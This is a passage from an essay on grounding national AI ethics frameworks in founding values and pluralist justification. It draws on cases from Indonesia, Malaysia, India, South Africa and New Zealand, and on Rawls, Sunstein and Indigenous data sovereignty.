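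Nezar hoped to finish by the end of September 2025, but the work has taken much longer. In June 2026, Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that the ministry had sent the ethics regulation and a companion regulation, the national AI roadmap, to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. But the ethics guidelines were still unfinished at the end of October, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), and the government was relying on its existing laws on electronic transactions and personal data.

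Parliament may get involved next. On 17 November 2026 a parliamentary commission proposed adding an AI bill to the 2027 legislative program. Putra (2026) reports in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* that the commission's deputy chair complained that Indonesia still had no specific AI law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore.

Some binding duties have come through a separate e-commerce regulation, which Indonesian shoppers will probably notice sooner than anything in the preamble to the ethics regulation. The e-commerce regulation took effect on 8 June 2026 and requires businesses to tell consumers when AI has generated, displayed, recommended or promoted what they are being offered, according to a tracker by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Platforms must also let people complain about AI-generated information and have it corrected.

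### Rukun Negara in Malaysia

Malaysia's founding principles also came out of a crisis. In May 1969, riots between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur killed nearly 200 people by the official count. The following year the government proclaimed the Rukun Negara, whose principles are belief in God, loyalty to King and country, the supremacy of the constitution, the rule of law, and courtesy and morality.

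Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. Their seven principles are fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. None of these headings is about God, the King or language, though inclusiveness could cover language. A deputy prime minister has called on people to apply the guidelines in line with Rukun Negara. Unlike the Indonesian approach, this would have users interpret a fairly standard list in light of the founding text.

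Following this advice, the principles on the constitution and the rule of law would add almost nothing to anyone's duties, because Malaysians already have to obey both. The principles on courtesy and loyalty could add quite a lot. Malaysian officials often warn against provocation on the "3Rs" of race, religion and royalty. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether Malaysia should keep its monarchy. A developer following only the seven principles would aim for an accurate and fair answer with arguments on both sides. A developer who also read "loyalty to King and country" strictly might have the chatbot decline the question.

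So Rukun Negara could pass the deletion test more easily than Pancasila's preamble does, but a Malaysian who wanted an open discussion would have preferred Rukun Negara to fail. The test shows only whether a founding value matters, not whether the country is better off when it does.

Someone who favors the founding text could answer that Malaysians have good reason to be careful, since people still alive remember 1969. A developer in California may not know which jokes about religion could start a fight in Penang. This is a serious point about local knowledge, but it would support a specific duty not to inflame hatred between communities much more than a general duty of loyalty.

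### Constitutional morality and the seven sutras in India

India is the most promising case, because its founding text, the constitution, is a long legal document that courts have interpreted in many decisions. In 2021 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published seven principles for responsible AI and connected them to "constitutional morality". The principles are safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values.

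B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, used the phrase "constitutional morality" in 1948 to mean a respect for constitutional forms that people have to learn. The Supreme Court later used it to distinguish the constitution's values from what most people believe. When the court decriminalized consensual gay sex in 2018, the judges held that constitutional morality had to prevail over social morality. An AI ethics framework that followed this principle would protect unpopular groups even if a survey showed that most citizens didn't want it to.

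A framework built on founding values could also define equality for engineers. Suppose a company audits an admissions system at an Indian public university and finds that applicants from some castes get in with lower scores. An auditor who thinks equality means ignoring caste would report this as bias. But India's constitution allows the state to reserve places for groups that have suffered long disadvantage, so the difference may be lawful. The constitution therefore changes how the audit result is interpreted, which the word "equality" alone could not do.

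Deleting the reference to constitutional morality would still make no difference to the university, since the constitution binds it whatever NITI Aayog writes. The deletion could matter for private companies, because many constitutional rights in India protect people mainly against the state. A private lender that followed the 2021 principles and interpreted them through the constitution would be voluntarily accepting standards that might not otherwise apply to it.

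India's later AI governance guidelines, which its information technology ministry issued in November 2025, are less encouraging. Their best-known part is a set of seven "sutras", a Sanskrit word for threads or short sayings: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The ministry took these from a committee that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had set up to consider AI in finance, even though an earlier draft of the ministry's report had received more than 2,500 submissions from the public and organizations.

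Replacing "sutra" with "principle" throughout would change nobody's duties. "Sutra" makes the list sound Indian, but its contents are mostly familiar.

"Innovation over restraint" is the exception. It ranks one consideration above another, which very few frameworks do, and it could affect many decisions. For example, it would give an official who was unsure whether to allow a new lending system a reason to allow it. However, the constitution does not obviously favor innovation over caution, and the 2021 principles included no such ranking. Two parts of India's government produced noticeably different lists under the same constitution. This is some of the best evidence that a founding text leaves drafters a great deal of freedom, and that much of a framework's content depends on who is drafting it and what they want AI for.

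### Ubuntu in South Africa

People often explain Ubuntu with a saying found in several southern African languages, that a person is a person through other people. Ubuntu's official status is less settled than Pancasila's. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 ended by calling for Ubuntu instead of victimization, but the final constitution of 1996 does not use the word. Judges have kept Ubuntu in South African law. When the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges cited it in support, alongside the rights to life and dignity.

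South Africa's government included Ubuntu in the draft national AI policy it published in April 2026, then withdrew the draft because some of the references were fictitious. The mistake was especially awkward for a policy that drew on local values. Readers who doubted that Ubuntu had anything definite to offer AI policy would have wanted to check the scholarship, but could no longer be confident that the cited works existed.

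The draft was withdrawn, so it imposes no duties that could be tested. Ubuntu's most distinctive contribution to a framework would probably concern what happens after something goes wrong. In a 2006 defamation case, Justice Yvonne Mokgoro drew on Ubuntu to argue that courts should pay more attention to apology and to restoring the relationship between the parties, and less to money.

Suppose a shop's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a man as a thief, and guards march him out in front of his neighbors. A standard principle of accountability would require the shop to correct its records and perhaps pay him. An Ubuntu approach would also require a public apology, because his neighbors saw the accusation and his standing among them is a large part of what he lost. If a drafter deleted Ubuntu from the framework, this duty would probably disappear. An apology also costs little, is easy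 to understand and is fairly hard to object to, so this duty is a better candidate than most of the others these founding values might support.

South Africans who don't speak a language with the word *ubuntu* may wonder whether the value is also theirs. This concern matters less because the framework doesn't require them to adopt a whole view of the person. Someone can want an apology from the shop, for example, without holding any theory about how people become persons.

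### People the founding text leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that a state philosophy can favor the majority, or the groups that the state officially recognizes, while appearing to represent everyone. Pancasila's first principle names no religion, but the Indonesian state has officially recognized six: Islam, Protestantism, Catholicism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Confucianism. For years, followers of older local faiths, such as Sunda Wiwitan in West Java, had to leave the religion line on their identity cards blank or claim a religion that wasn't theirs. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the state must let them record their beliefs.

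If a ministry trains a fraud detector on old records of this kind, the system may learn to treat a blank religion line as suspicious and flag followers of local faiths more often than other people. A framework with "belief in God" at the top would not obviously require the developer to check for this. An Indonesian atheist would have even less reason to feel included, since she doesn't hold the belief named in the first principle. Malaysia's Rukun Negara also begins with belief in God. Another of its principles is upholding the constitution, which makes Islam the religion of the federation and gives Malays and the Indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak a special position.

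Governments have also used founding texts against their opponents. In Indonesia under President Suharto, a 1985 law forced every social organization to adopt Pancasila as its sole foundation, which gave officials a way to control religious and political groups. The country's current criminal code, in force since January 2026, still makes it a crime to publicly spread ideas that conflict with Pancasila, except for academic study. A cautious company could easily conclude that its chatbot should never criticize Pancasila.

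Defenders have several replies, including a good historical one. Without the compromise of 1945, minorities might have had to live under a text that openly favored the majority's religion. A Hindu in Bali can cite the first principle in her own defense, and a Muslim official who learned it at school will find it hard to deny that it covers her. In India, judges have used constitutional morality to protect a minority from majority opinion. Founding texts can therefore help some of the people critics worry about.

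However, the replies work much better for groups that the text already recognizes than for those it leaves out. They also depend on who interprets the text. A ministry that answers to the majority will usually decide what national unity requires of an AI system, and unity can support opposite rules. One official may conclude that public services should work in Javanese, Sundanese and as many of Indonesia's other languages as possible, so that every group feels at home, while another may think that a single national language holds Indonesia together. Ramzy M.'s proposals would require screen-reader access and an offline way to report incidents, but they call for a reporting system only in Indonesian.

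The same thing happens with the school that has 100 places. Belief in God gives the smaller community a reason to want its children admitted first, while national unity gives everyone else a reason to want the two communities in the same classrooms. A drafter who chooses between these two principles will have to tell one community that it has misunderstood the nation's values, which may be harder to accept than losing a vote.

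Hogenhout's layers would reduce the risk, as long as the founding text could add duties to the human rights in the bottom layer but not remove any protection. Ubuntu's apology would easily meet that condition, but a ban on criticizing the state philosophy would not. Indonesia shows why the order of the layers matters. Its constitution lists many human rights but also lets the law limit many of them on grounds that include religious values. A follower of a local faith who relied on the founding text for protection would therefore need a judge who read it generously, and the followers of Sunda Wiwitan waited 72 years for such a reading.

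## Agreeing on principles for different reasons

If drafters open a framework with belief in God, they ask an atheist to accept a religious reason for rules she may already support. For example, she might want public services to work in regional languages because her grandmother speaks only Sundanese, while her neighbor wants the same thing because he believes God made the different peoples and their languages. Some drafters would therefore state the rule without giving a reason.

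One view about how to justify a national AI ethics framework is that its drafters should not rely on any religion or complete philosophy of life, and that citizens can accept the text for their own reasons. Because this view is about justification, it can be combined with different lists of principles. Human rights are the most popular candidate.

### Why free people keep disagreeing

The best-known argument for this approach is in Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). Rawls began with what he called the fact of pluralism, that citizens of a democracy hold conflicting views about the meaning and purpose of life. (Despite the name, this is value diversity, not Berlin's value pluralism.) He thought the disagreement was permanent, because people who enjoy basic liberties will continue to hold diverse views, and a government could keep everyone agreed on a single doctrine only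 by using its power oppressively.

In his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls explained why people might still disagree about moral questions after long discussion, even if none of them were stupid or arguing in bad faith. The evidence is complicated, and people who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, partly because they have led different lives. For example, a nurse and a soldier who are equally honest and clever may disagree about what adults owe their aging parents. Rawls called these sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgment". He thought that reasonable people who recognized them would not use the state to force their own doctrine on others.

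Rawls's solution was to look for principles that apply only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions. He would start from ideas already familiar in a democracy's public life, such as the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. He would not derive the principles from Catholicism, or even from the liberalism of Kant or Mill, because those doctrines include ideals of how to live that many citizens don't share. If people with opposing doctrines all accept the principles on moral grounds, they have reached an overlapping consensus.

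Rawls illustrated this with three groups who support the same basic liberties. Religious believers support them because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Kant or Mill support them because they value autonomy or individuality. The third group has no complete philosophy but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. He compared the shared principles to theorems that people reach from different premises.

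A believer might object that a government that leaves God out treats the truth as unimportant. Rawls replied that the government neither affirms nor denies her religious doctrine, which can still be her reason for believing the principles are true.

### A consensus or a truce

People also follow rules they don't believe in because breaking them would do them too much harm. Rawls called this a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty that two rival states observe while it suits them. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Any toleration they accepted was a truce that either side would have dropped once it became dominant.

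We can tell a consensus from a truce by asking what people would do if they gained power. Suppose the country with the 100 school places adopts the compromise that reserves half of them for the school's own faith. If the larger community accepts this only because its party needs the smaller community's votes in parliament, the rule will probably last only until the party can govern without them. If the larger community thinks that all parents should have a good chance of a school of their own faith, it will keep the rule even after winning every seat.

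The text of the rule would be identical in both cases, and counting how many citizens support a principle would not be enough to tell them apart. An official would have to find out people's reasons, which is awkward for a method that depends on not asking for them.

Rawls also thought that a truce could turn into a consensus. Most people have not worked out how their religion or philosophy bears on every political question. They may come to value a rule after living under it for a while, and if they later notice that it conflicts with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. This is a plausible account of how religious toleration took hold in Europe, but that process lasted generations, and no AI framework is a generation old yet.

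Rawls also thought that only a few questions of political justice have generally acceptable answers, and he mainly wanted agreement on constitutional essentials. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that reasonable people disagree about most political questions too. He thought they share so little that citizens end up appealing to their own doctrines anyway when they justify using the state's power. A ban on secret surveillance of a religious minority is close to the basic liberties that Rawls had in mind, but a rule about what a chatbot company must publish about its training data is not. Drafters who took Rawls's argument seriously would therefore write a short framework.

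### Maritain and Taylor on agreement without shared reasons

The idea that people can agree on principles for different reasons is older than Rawls. In 1947 and 1948, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO sent a survey about human rights to thinkers in many countries. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote in his 1949 introduction to the published answers that he was certain only his own justification of human rights had a firm foundation in truth, but that this did not stop him from agreeing in practice with people who were just as certain of a different one. According to the Catholic Herald, Maritain later recalled that people with very opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights and explained, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

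The survey is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than this story suggests. According to UNESCO, Jacques Havet, who coordinated it, wrote at the time that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups". But the anthropologist Goodale, who collected the survey's documents in *Letters to the Contrary*, thinks it implausible that the answers showed human rights to be universal. The 1949 book contained 30 answers, and Goodale found 22 more in the archives, along with several refusals. Morris Ernst, who cofounded the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the world was "finished with the era of passing general resolutions" about liberty. None of this undermines Maritain's point that people can agree on a list without agreeing on its foundation, because that point doesn't depend on how many people agreed.

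The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed the idea further in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), where he asked what it would take for the world's cultures to agree on human rights without being forced to. Like Rawls, he hoped that people would agree on norms of conduct while keeping their own justifications for them. But he noticed that the word "right" already implies part of a justification.

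Taylor used the example of killing to show how a right differs from a prohibition. Many societies have held that it is wrong to kill someone. A person with a *right* to life also has some control over that protection, with a role in enforcing it and, in principle, the ability to waive it. Taylor pointed out that Locke had to call certain rights "inalienable" to rule out waiving them. In the West, talk of rights developed alongside a philosophy that puts great weight on individuals and their consent. Taylor thought other societies might adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or the reverse, though he suspected that both would need modifying.

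Even if a drafter deletes every mention of God, Kant and the nation from the preamble, the vocabulary of the rules will still reflect some of the reasons for adopting them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave those reasons out.

### Sunstein on agreeing about cases

Rawls was mainly interested in people who agree on abstract principles while disagreeing about particulars, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in people who agree on particulars despite disagreeing about principles. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) observed that people can want to protect an endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because the species helps keep an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day provide a medicine. They can pass a law protecting it without deciding whose reason is right, which Sunstein called an incompletely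 theorized agreement.

One of his examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence detailed enough to set sentences by how well they deterred crime. So they gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein admitted that this might have built in old ignorance or prejudice. (Anyone who trains an AI system on old court decisions runs the same risk.)

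He thought such agreements suited courts especially well. Judges have many cases and little time, and they can show respect by not attacking anyone's deepest beliefs unnecessarily. People who lose under a narrow ruling "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has told them that their whole outlook is wrong.

However, Sunstein also used the term for agreements that settle much less. People may agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they all favor racial equality but are divided on affirmative action. Legislators often create agencies this way, agreeing that regulation should be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving others to work out what that means. Most AI ethics frameworks are agreements of this sort. A government that announces seven principles hasn't settled any cases, so it can't claim the advantages that Sunstein found in settling them.

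### How Gabriel and Stix and Maas apply these ideas to AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, brought Rawls's ideas into the debate about AI and values. Gabriel thought that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, so designers should look for fair principles instead. Prabhakaran and colleagues later built their case for human rights on that paper.

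Besides looking for an overlapping consensus, Gabriel considered finding principles for AI by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, or by combining everyone's views through a fair voting rule. Gabriel found it appealing to align AI with the principles that its own society endorses, which is roughly what a national framework is for. But this would work only up to a point, because a society may widely support something oppressive and AI systems operate across borders.

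Gabriel also asked whether the existing lists of AI principles already form an overlapping consensus, and concluded that saying so "may be premature". A real consensus would have to include people who had been left out, give concrete guidance, and still hold after people had seen the principles in use. For example, two people may both want fair AI when one means only that the system should be free of bias and the other also cares about who gains and loses from the technology.

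Stix and Maas (2021) brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group at the time. They were concerned about a split among AI policy experts, some of whom worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about much more powerful future systems. They proposed that the two camps back the same policies for their own reasons. Both camps, for example, have reason to want action against AI-generated disinformation. Stix and Maas thought the approach makes sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent.

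Stix and Maas cautioned that an agreement people reach for different reasons may break down unexpectedly, because nobody has worked out where it ends. They saw it as a stopgap that may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. The worst outcome is that people agree only on something vague, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI development, and then stop discussing their differences without having a usable policy. Stix and Maas recommended agreeing on something much more specific, like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

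Stix and Maas's argument is about experts, and applying it to religious or ethnic groups is a further step. Experts disagree partly about predictions, which time may settle, so a stopgap agreement is reasonable. Rawls expected disagreement about religion to last, so a country that relied on a stopgap for it might need one forever. An expert who dislikes the joint policy can also stay out of the coalition, while a citizen who dislikes the national framework still has to deal with the benefits office. Stix and Maas mentioned that others had proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for cooperation on AI across cultures, but they did not extend their own proposal that far.

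### One rule and three reasons

People with very different outlooks could support a framework that lets a person ask for a human to review an automated decision about her. For example, a woman could ask for a review if an AI system refused her application for housing benefit. The Indonesian civil society groups want a rule like this.

A religious supporter might say that her life is sacred and that anyone who passes judgment on her must answer to God for it, which a computer can't do. A communal supporter, perhaps someone who believes in Ubuntu, might say that her dignity depends on her relationships with other people. If the community refuses to help her, one of its members should at least have to look at her case. A liberal would say that it is her life and she should be able to challenge decisions that shape it. Gabriel gives a similar reason for human control of AI, that it reflects the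 value of people's own autonomy.

All three would vote for the sentence without first having to convert one another. Their agreement has a practical effect, since the benefits office will have to employ people to do the reviews.

Suppose the office introduces a form that lets applicants give up their right to a review and get a decision the same day. Those who don't sign wait six weeks. The woman was always free not to ask for a review, but if she signs, she can't change her mind after she sees the result. The three supporters may well disagree about whether the office should be allowed to offer this choice.

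| Reason for the rule | May she sign away the review? |
|---|---|
| Liberal: she should control her own life | Yes, if she understands the form and has a real choice |
| Communal: members of a community owe each other attention | Not on her own, because other people depend on the reviews too |
| Religious: whoever judges her answers to God | No, because her consent doesn't release the official from his duty |

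For the liberal, the right exists for the woman's sake, so she can trade it for something she wants more. (Some liberals would add that a woman with rent due tomorrow hasn't got much of a choice.)

The communal supporter has a good argument that each person who signs makes it slightly more likely that mistakes in her neighbors' cases will go unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 sign, and the system gets 5% of cases wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 45 of the 50 affect people who signed. The office will hear about the other five at most, and may never notice that the system misreads addresses in one district.

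The religious supporter cares most about the official's duty. If the official owes it to God to judge carefully, the applicant can't release him from that duty by ticking a box. Other believers might well disagree, since many religious traditions give weight to free consent. But they would be disagreeing about what God requires, which the liberal doesn't think is relevant.

The sentence in the framework doesn't settle these questions, and no wording would be completely neutral. As Taylor's point about rights suggests, "every person has a right to human review" sounds as if the person can waive the review, while "an official shall review every refusal" sounds as if the review must happen whether or not the person wants it.

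Even detailed legislation can leave some questions open. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can consent to a fully automated decision with serious effects on her, but she keeps a right to human intervention. The regulation has no express rule on whether she can give up that right.

Leaving out the reasons helps drafters agree on a text, but it postpones disputes about what the text covers. People normally use the reason for a rule to decide cases that its wording doesn't cover. If the drafters gave no reason, whoever interprets the rule will have to supply one, and the disagreement the drafters avoided will return. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems whose developers write their values as principles in ordinary language. Someone or something still has to apply the principles to cases, and the values then conflict again.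 The history of human rights fits this pattern. Toope observed in *Cultural Diversity and Human Rights* that tensions increased when attention moved from setting standards to implementing them.

Rawls wrote that agreement on a conception of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to reason about applying it and what counts as evidence. He suggested that they rely only on common sense and uncontroversial science. That would help establish how many mistakes the office is missing, but it would not settle whether the woman may sign.

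### Settling the disputes case by case

Defenders can reply that nobody needs to decide in advance whether people may ever waive a review. Suppose the woman signs the form, loses her benefit and appeals. The liberal on the appeal panel thinks six weeks without money left her no real choice. The communal member thinks the form hides mistakes that affect the whole district, and the religious member thinks the official neglected his duty. They can all agree to strike down this form.

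The next case might concern a shopper who gave up human review of a discount on running shoes. The panel could let that waiver stand because so little was at stake. After 20 or 30 such cases, the country would have a fairly good rule about waivers without anyone needing to deduce it from a theory. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) supports this approach for AI, in which people treat agreed cases as settled and reason from them to new ones by analogy. The approach also lets people learn from experience with AI systems before they commit themselves, much as Sunstein wanted the law to stay open to new facts.

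This is a good reply where there is a panel to hear complaints, but many frameworks don't have one. In a voluntary framework without one, the office that designed the form will usually decide what the rule means. Signatories are also unlikely to bring many test cases, because they have agreed not to complain. And the office's software will treat thousands of people the same way within days, whereas a judge can consider one applicant at a time.

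Case-by-case reasoning can also go wrong when the people doing it share a prejudice. Sunstein gives the example of people who at one time might think homosexual relations were akin to incest, and later find the analogy bizarre. If most of the panel come from the larger community, the comparisons that seem obvious to them may not seem obvious to anyone else.

Agonists such as Mouffe would add that silence hides who has lost. Defenders can be open about it, though. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper about AI assistants, counts the later Rawls among the thinkers who want conflicts of value to be visible in deliberation and "not smoothed over". Drafters could keep the rule free of religion and philosophy, and publish an accompanying note that states the three supporters' reasons and their disagreement about waivers. They could also name the body that will decide.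 The three supporters may find it harder to agree on that body's members than on the rule.

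## Giving communities their own standing in the framework

Some people argue that certain communities should have seats on that body by right, and might also decide some matters on their own. They think a framework in a diverse country should have more than one author. Each of these communities would be a party to the text, with principles or authority of its own, rather than depending on officials to notice its comments in a consultation.

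A national average can almost completely hide the views of a small community. Suppose officials ask 1,000 people whether a company may train an AI system on the country's hospital records, and 100 of them belong to a minority. If 95% of the majority say yes but only 10% of the minority do, overall support is 86.5%. If everyone in the minority said no, overall support would still be 85.5%.

### Why equal citizens might need different rights

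The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made the best-known liberal case for group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He started from individual freedom. People can only choose how to live from the options they know about, and they mostly learn what those options are and why they matter from a culture with its own language and institutions. A state can't be neutral about culture as it can about religion, because it has to run its courts and schools in some language. The majority therefore automatically gets support for its culture, while a minority has to struggle to keep its own. Because nobody chooses the culture they grow up in, Kymlicka thought this disadvantage was unfair and that equality could require what he called group-differentiated rights.

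The argument applies well to AI. A chatbot trained mostly on text in the majority's language will usually work best in that language, even though no one voted to favor it.

Kymlicka distinguished rights of self-government, rights to special representation, and rights that help ethnic and religious groups express their culture within the wider society. In AI policy, these might give a people control over its own data, seats on an oversight board, and public money for speech recognition in its language. He thought that self-government was mainly for national minorities, including Indigenous peoples, who had governed themselves before a larger state absorbed them, and that immigrants had a weaker claim because most had chosen to move. This distinction keeps the number of parties manageable, but Kymlicka recognized that some groups fit neither category, such as African Americans, whose ancestors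 were brought to the United States as slaves.

Many Indigenous advocates think their communities never lost this authority, so they would not accept that a fair-minded state grants it to them. In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the country's founding treaty, found in 2014 that the chiefs who signed it had not given up their sovereignty. A government that takes this view negotiates with a community as a partner, and the community's size matters much less.

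The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave a more practical reason for sharing power. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he argued that it helped explain why some deeply divided countries, such as the Netherlands, had been stable democracies. He identified four arrangements: leaders of all the main groups govern together, each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, groups share public jobs and money in proportion to their size, and each runs its own affairs where it can. In 1917, the Dutch settled a long dispute about education by agreeing to fund religious schools on the same terms as state schools.

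A veto is harder to use well than school funding because it favors whoever likes things as they are. Suppose the school with 100 places already uses a lottery, which gives the larger community 60 places on average. That community can keep the lottery forever by vetoing every other rule.

Formal power-sharing also requires naming the groups that share power. Bosnia's constitution reserves the country's three-member presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that this rule discriminated against two citizens, Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, because neither could stand for the presidency. An AI council with one seat for each recognized community would treat an atheist or the child of a mixed marriage in much the same way.

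### Authority over data

Indigenous peoples have mostly pursued this kind of authority through Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that a people has authority over data about its members, lands and knowledge. A small people can rarely write its country's AI law, but it may be able to withhold data that developers need to make a system work for its members or in its language.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. They concern who benefits from data and who makes decisions about it. Advocates of open data already had the FAIR principles, which focus on making data easy to share and say that it should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A health ministry applying CARE might consider who would benefit and who should decide before using an Indigenous people's medical records to train a system that predicts diabetes.

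| Principle | What the ministry might have to do |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Show that the people will gain, for instance through earlier treatment at clinics they use |
| Authority to control | Get agreement from the people's own institutions on whether to use the records, and how |
| Responsibility | Report back on how it uses the records, and help the people build their own expertise |
| Ethics | Let the people judge the harms and benefits, including those of later uses |

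The second principle goes furthest beyond ordinary privacy law, which gives rights to each patient and often stops applying once records are anonymous. Suppose an insurer learns from anonymous records that diabetes is common in certain villages and raises its prices there. Everyone in those villages pays more, even though the insurer has not identified any of them. The Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), a report by New Zealand's official human rights body, makes the general point that AI's reach comes from patterns across whole populations, so one person's data routinely affects others.

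The 2020 position paper on Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence was about design more than data. Edited by Jason Edward Lewis, a professor in Montreal, it came out of two workshops in Honolulu in 2019 with Indigenous participants from several countries. Under its guidelines, designers should begin with the needs of a particular place and community, and consider everything a system depends on, from the mining of its metals to its disposal. In one chapter, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite and her collaborators use the steps for building a sweat lodge as a model for building a computer ethically. The contributors did not claim to speak for all Indigenous people, or even to agree with one another. A ministry would therefore have to consult the people who live where the system will operate, because adding one "Indigenous chapter" to its framework wouldn't satisfy the guidelines.

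### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

New Zealand is a good place to see what happens when a government writes an Indigenous people into its rules for AI. In 1840, Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, allowed the Crown to govern but guaranteed the chiefs' authority over their lands and treasured things. Many Māori count data about themselves among those treasures.

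The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) is a voluntary text for government agencies. Under the heading "Partnership", agencies commit to embedding a Māori perspective in how they develop and use algorithms, consistent with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. They are required to apply the Charter only where they themselves rate the risk as high. The Charter also leaves out Māori data sovereignty, on the ground that it is complex and needs "separate consideration".

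Māori critics had some influence on this wording. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, commented on an earlier draft. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) asked what embedding a Māori perspective meant, how anyone would monitor it, and why the draft did not refer directly to the Treaty. According to the New Zealand Government's *Report to the Minister of Statistics*, officials revised the text after the consultation to align it better with the Treaty. The final commitment mentions the Treaty, but it keeps the vague phrase about a Māori perspective, and there is no independent check on whether agencies comply.

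The network had mainly asked for regulation, with ways to get redress and with Māori involved in governing data at every level. It received a reference to the Treaty instead of the authority it had asked for. In practice, an agency could hire a Māori adviser, listen politely, do what it had already planned, and say that it had embedded a Māori perspective, even if Māori had not agreed to the plan.

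The Charter is still in place, and the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm charter* page (last reviewed in June 2023) lists 29 signatories, but follow-up has been slow. Bocacao (2026), in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, sorted the recommendations of an official review into seven groups and found that the government had completed only two. One of the unfinished groups was detailed guidance on working with Māori. Most of the progress there came from outside government, when Te Kāhui Raraunga, the data arm of a national forum of tribal leaders, wrote its own model for governing AI.

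That model includes regular monitoring for bias and the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice emerges, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). Te Kāhui Raraunga also wants an independent monitoring body, a public register of government algorithms and an overhaul of the Charter.

The government's newer documents give the Treaty less prominence. *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the business ministry (MBIE), takes its ethical framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and never mentions the Treaty. It does include a short case study that acknowledges the danger of companies training AI on Māori knowledge without consent. The *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* lists the Treaty under "policy context", with privacy and copyright law, but not among its five principles.

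Māori data sovereignty appears in official guidance instead. The New Zealand Government's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* describes it as a right of Māori to collect and own their data and choose who uses it. This is close to what Te Mana Raraunga wanted, but guidance for businesses doesn't give a tribe a way to stop a business from using its data.

The Human Rights Commission argued in August 2026 that Māori must have meaningful influence over how AI systems are governed and used, and that any national approach should treat Māori data sovereignty as foundational. A spokesperson for the responsible minister said the minister would consider the recommendations "in due course", according to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026).

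Meanwhile, the government was planning to weaken or remove references to the Treaty in 19 laws, including the Data and Statistics Act and a law covering digital identity. It said it wanted to make the law clearer. The Human Rights Commission's *What the Treaty clause review means for Māori and Aotearoa New Zealand* explains that the remaining clauses would require officials, at most, to "take into account" the Treaty. In July, Tukaki (2026) reported in *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms* that the Tribunal had recommended an immediate pause. By September, three new bills on Treaty references were before Parliament, according to Tukaki (2026) in *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash*.

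So even in New Zealand, a parliamentary majority or a minister can withdraw most of the recognition Māori have in AI policy. Lijphart's veto was meant to solve this problem. Courts may protect some of that recognition. In her foreword to the Human Rights Commission's report, Dayle Takitimu, who leads the Commission's work on Indigenous rights, cites a High Court ruling that officials must respect the Treaty when they use legal powers that affect Māori interests, even if the relevant law doesn't mention it.

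### Australia and Canada

Indigenous bodies in Australia and Canada have made similar claims with less to show for them in AI policy.

In 2018 an Australian collective called Maiam nayri Wingara, together with the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute, brought Indigenous delegates to Canberra. The delegates claimed a right to control the whole "data ecosystem", from the creation of data to the infrastructure that holds it. The government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, and none of them is about Indigenous peoples or their data. Since 2024 a separate federal framework, which the AI principles don't mention, has asked agencies to work in partnership with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on data about them.

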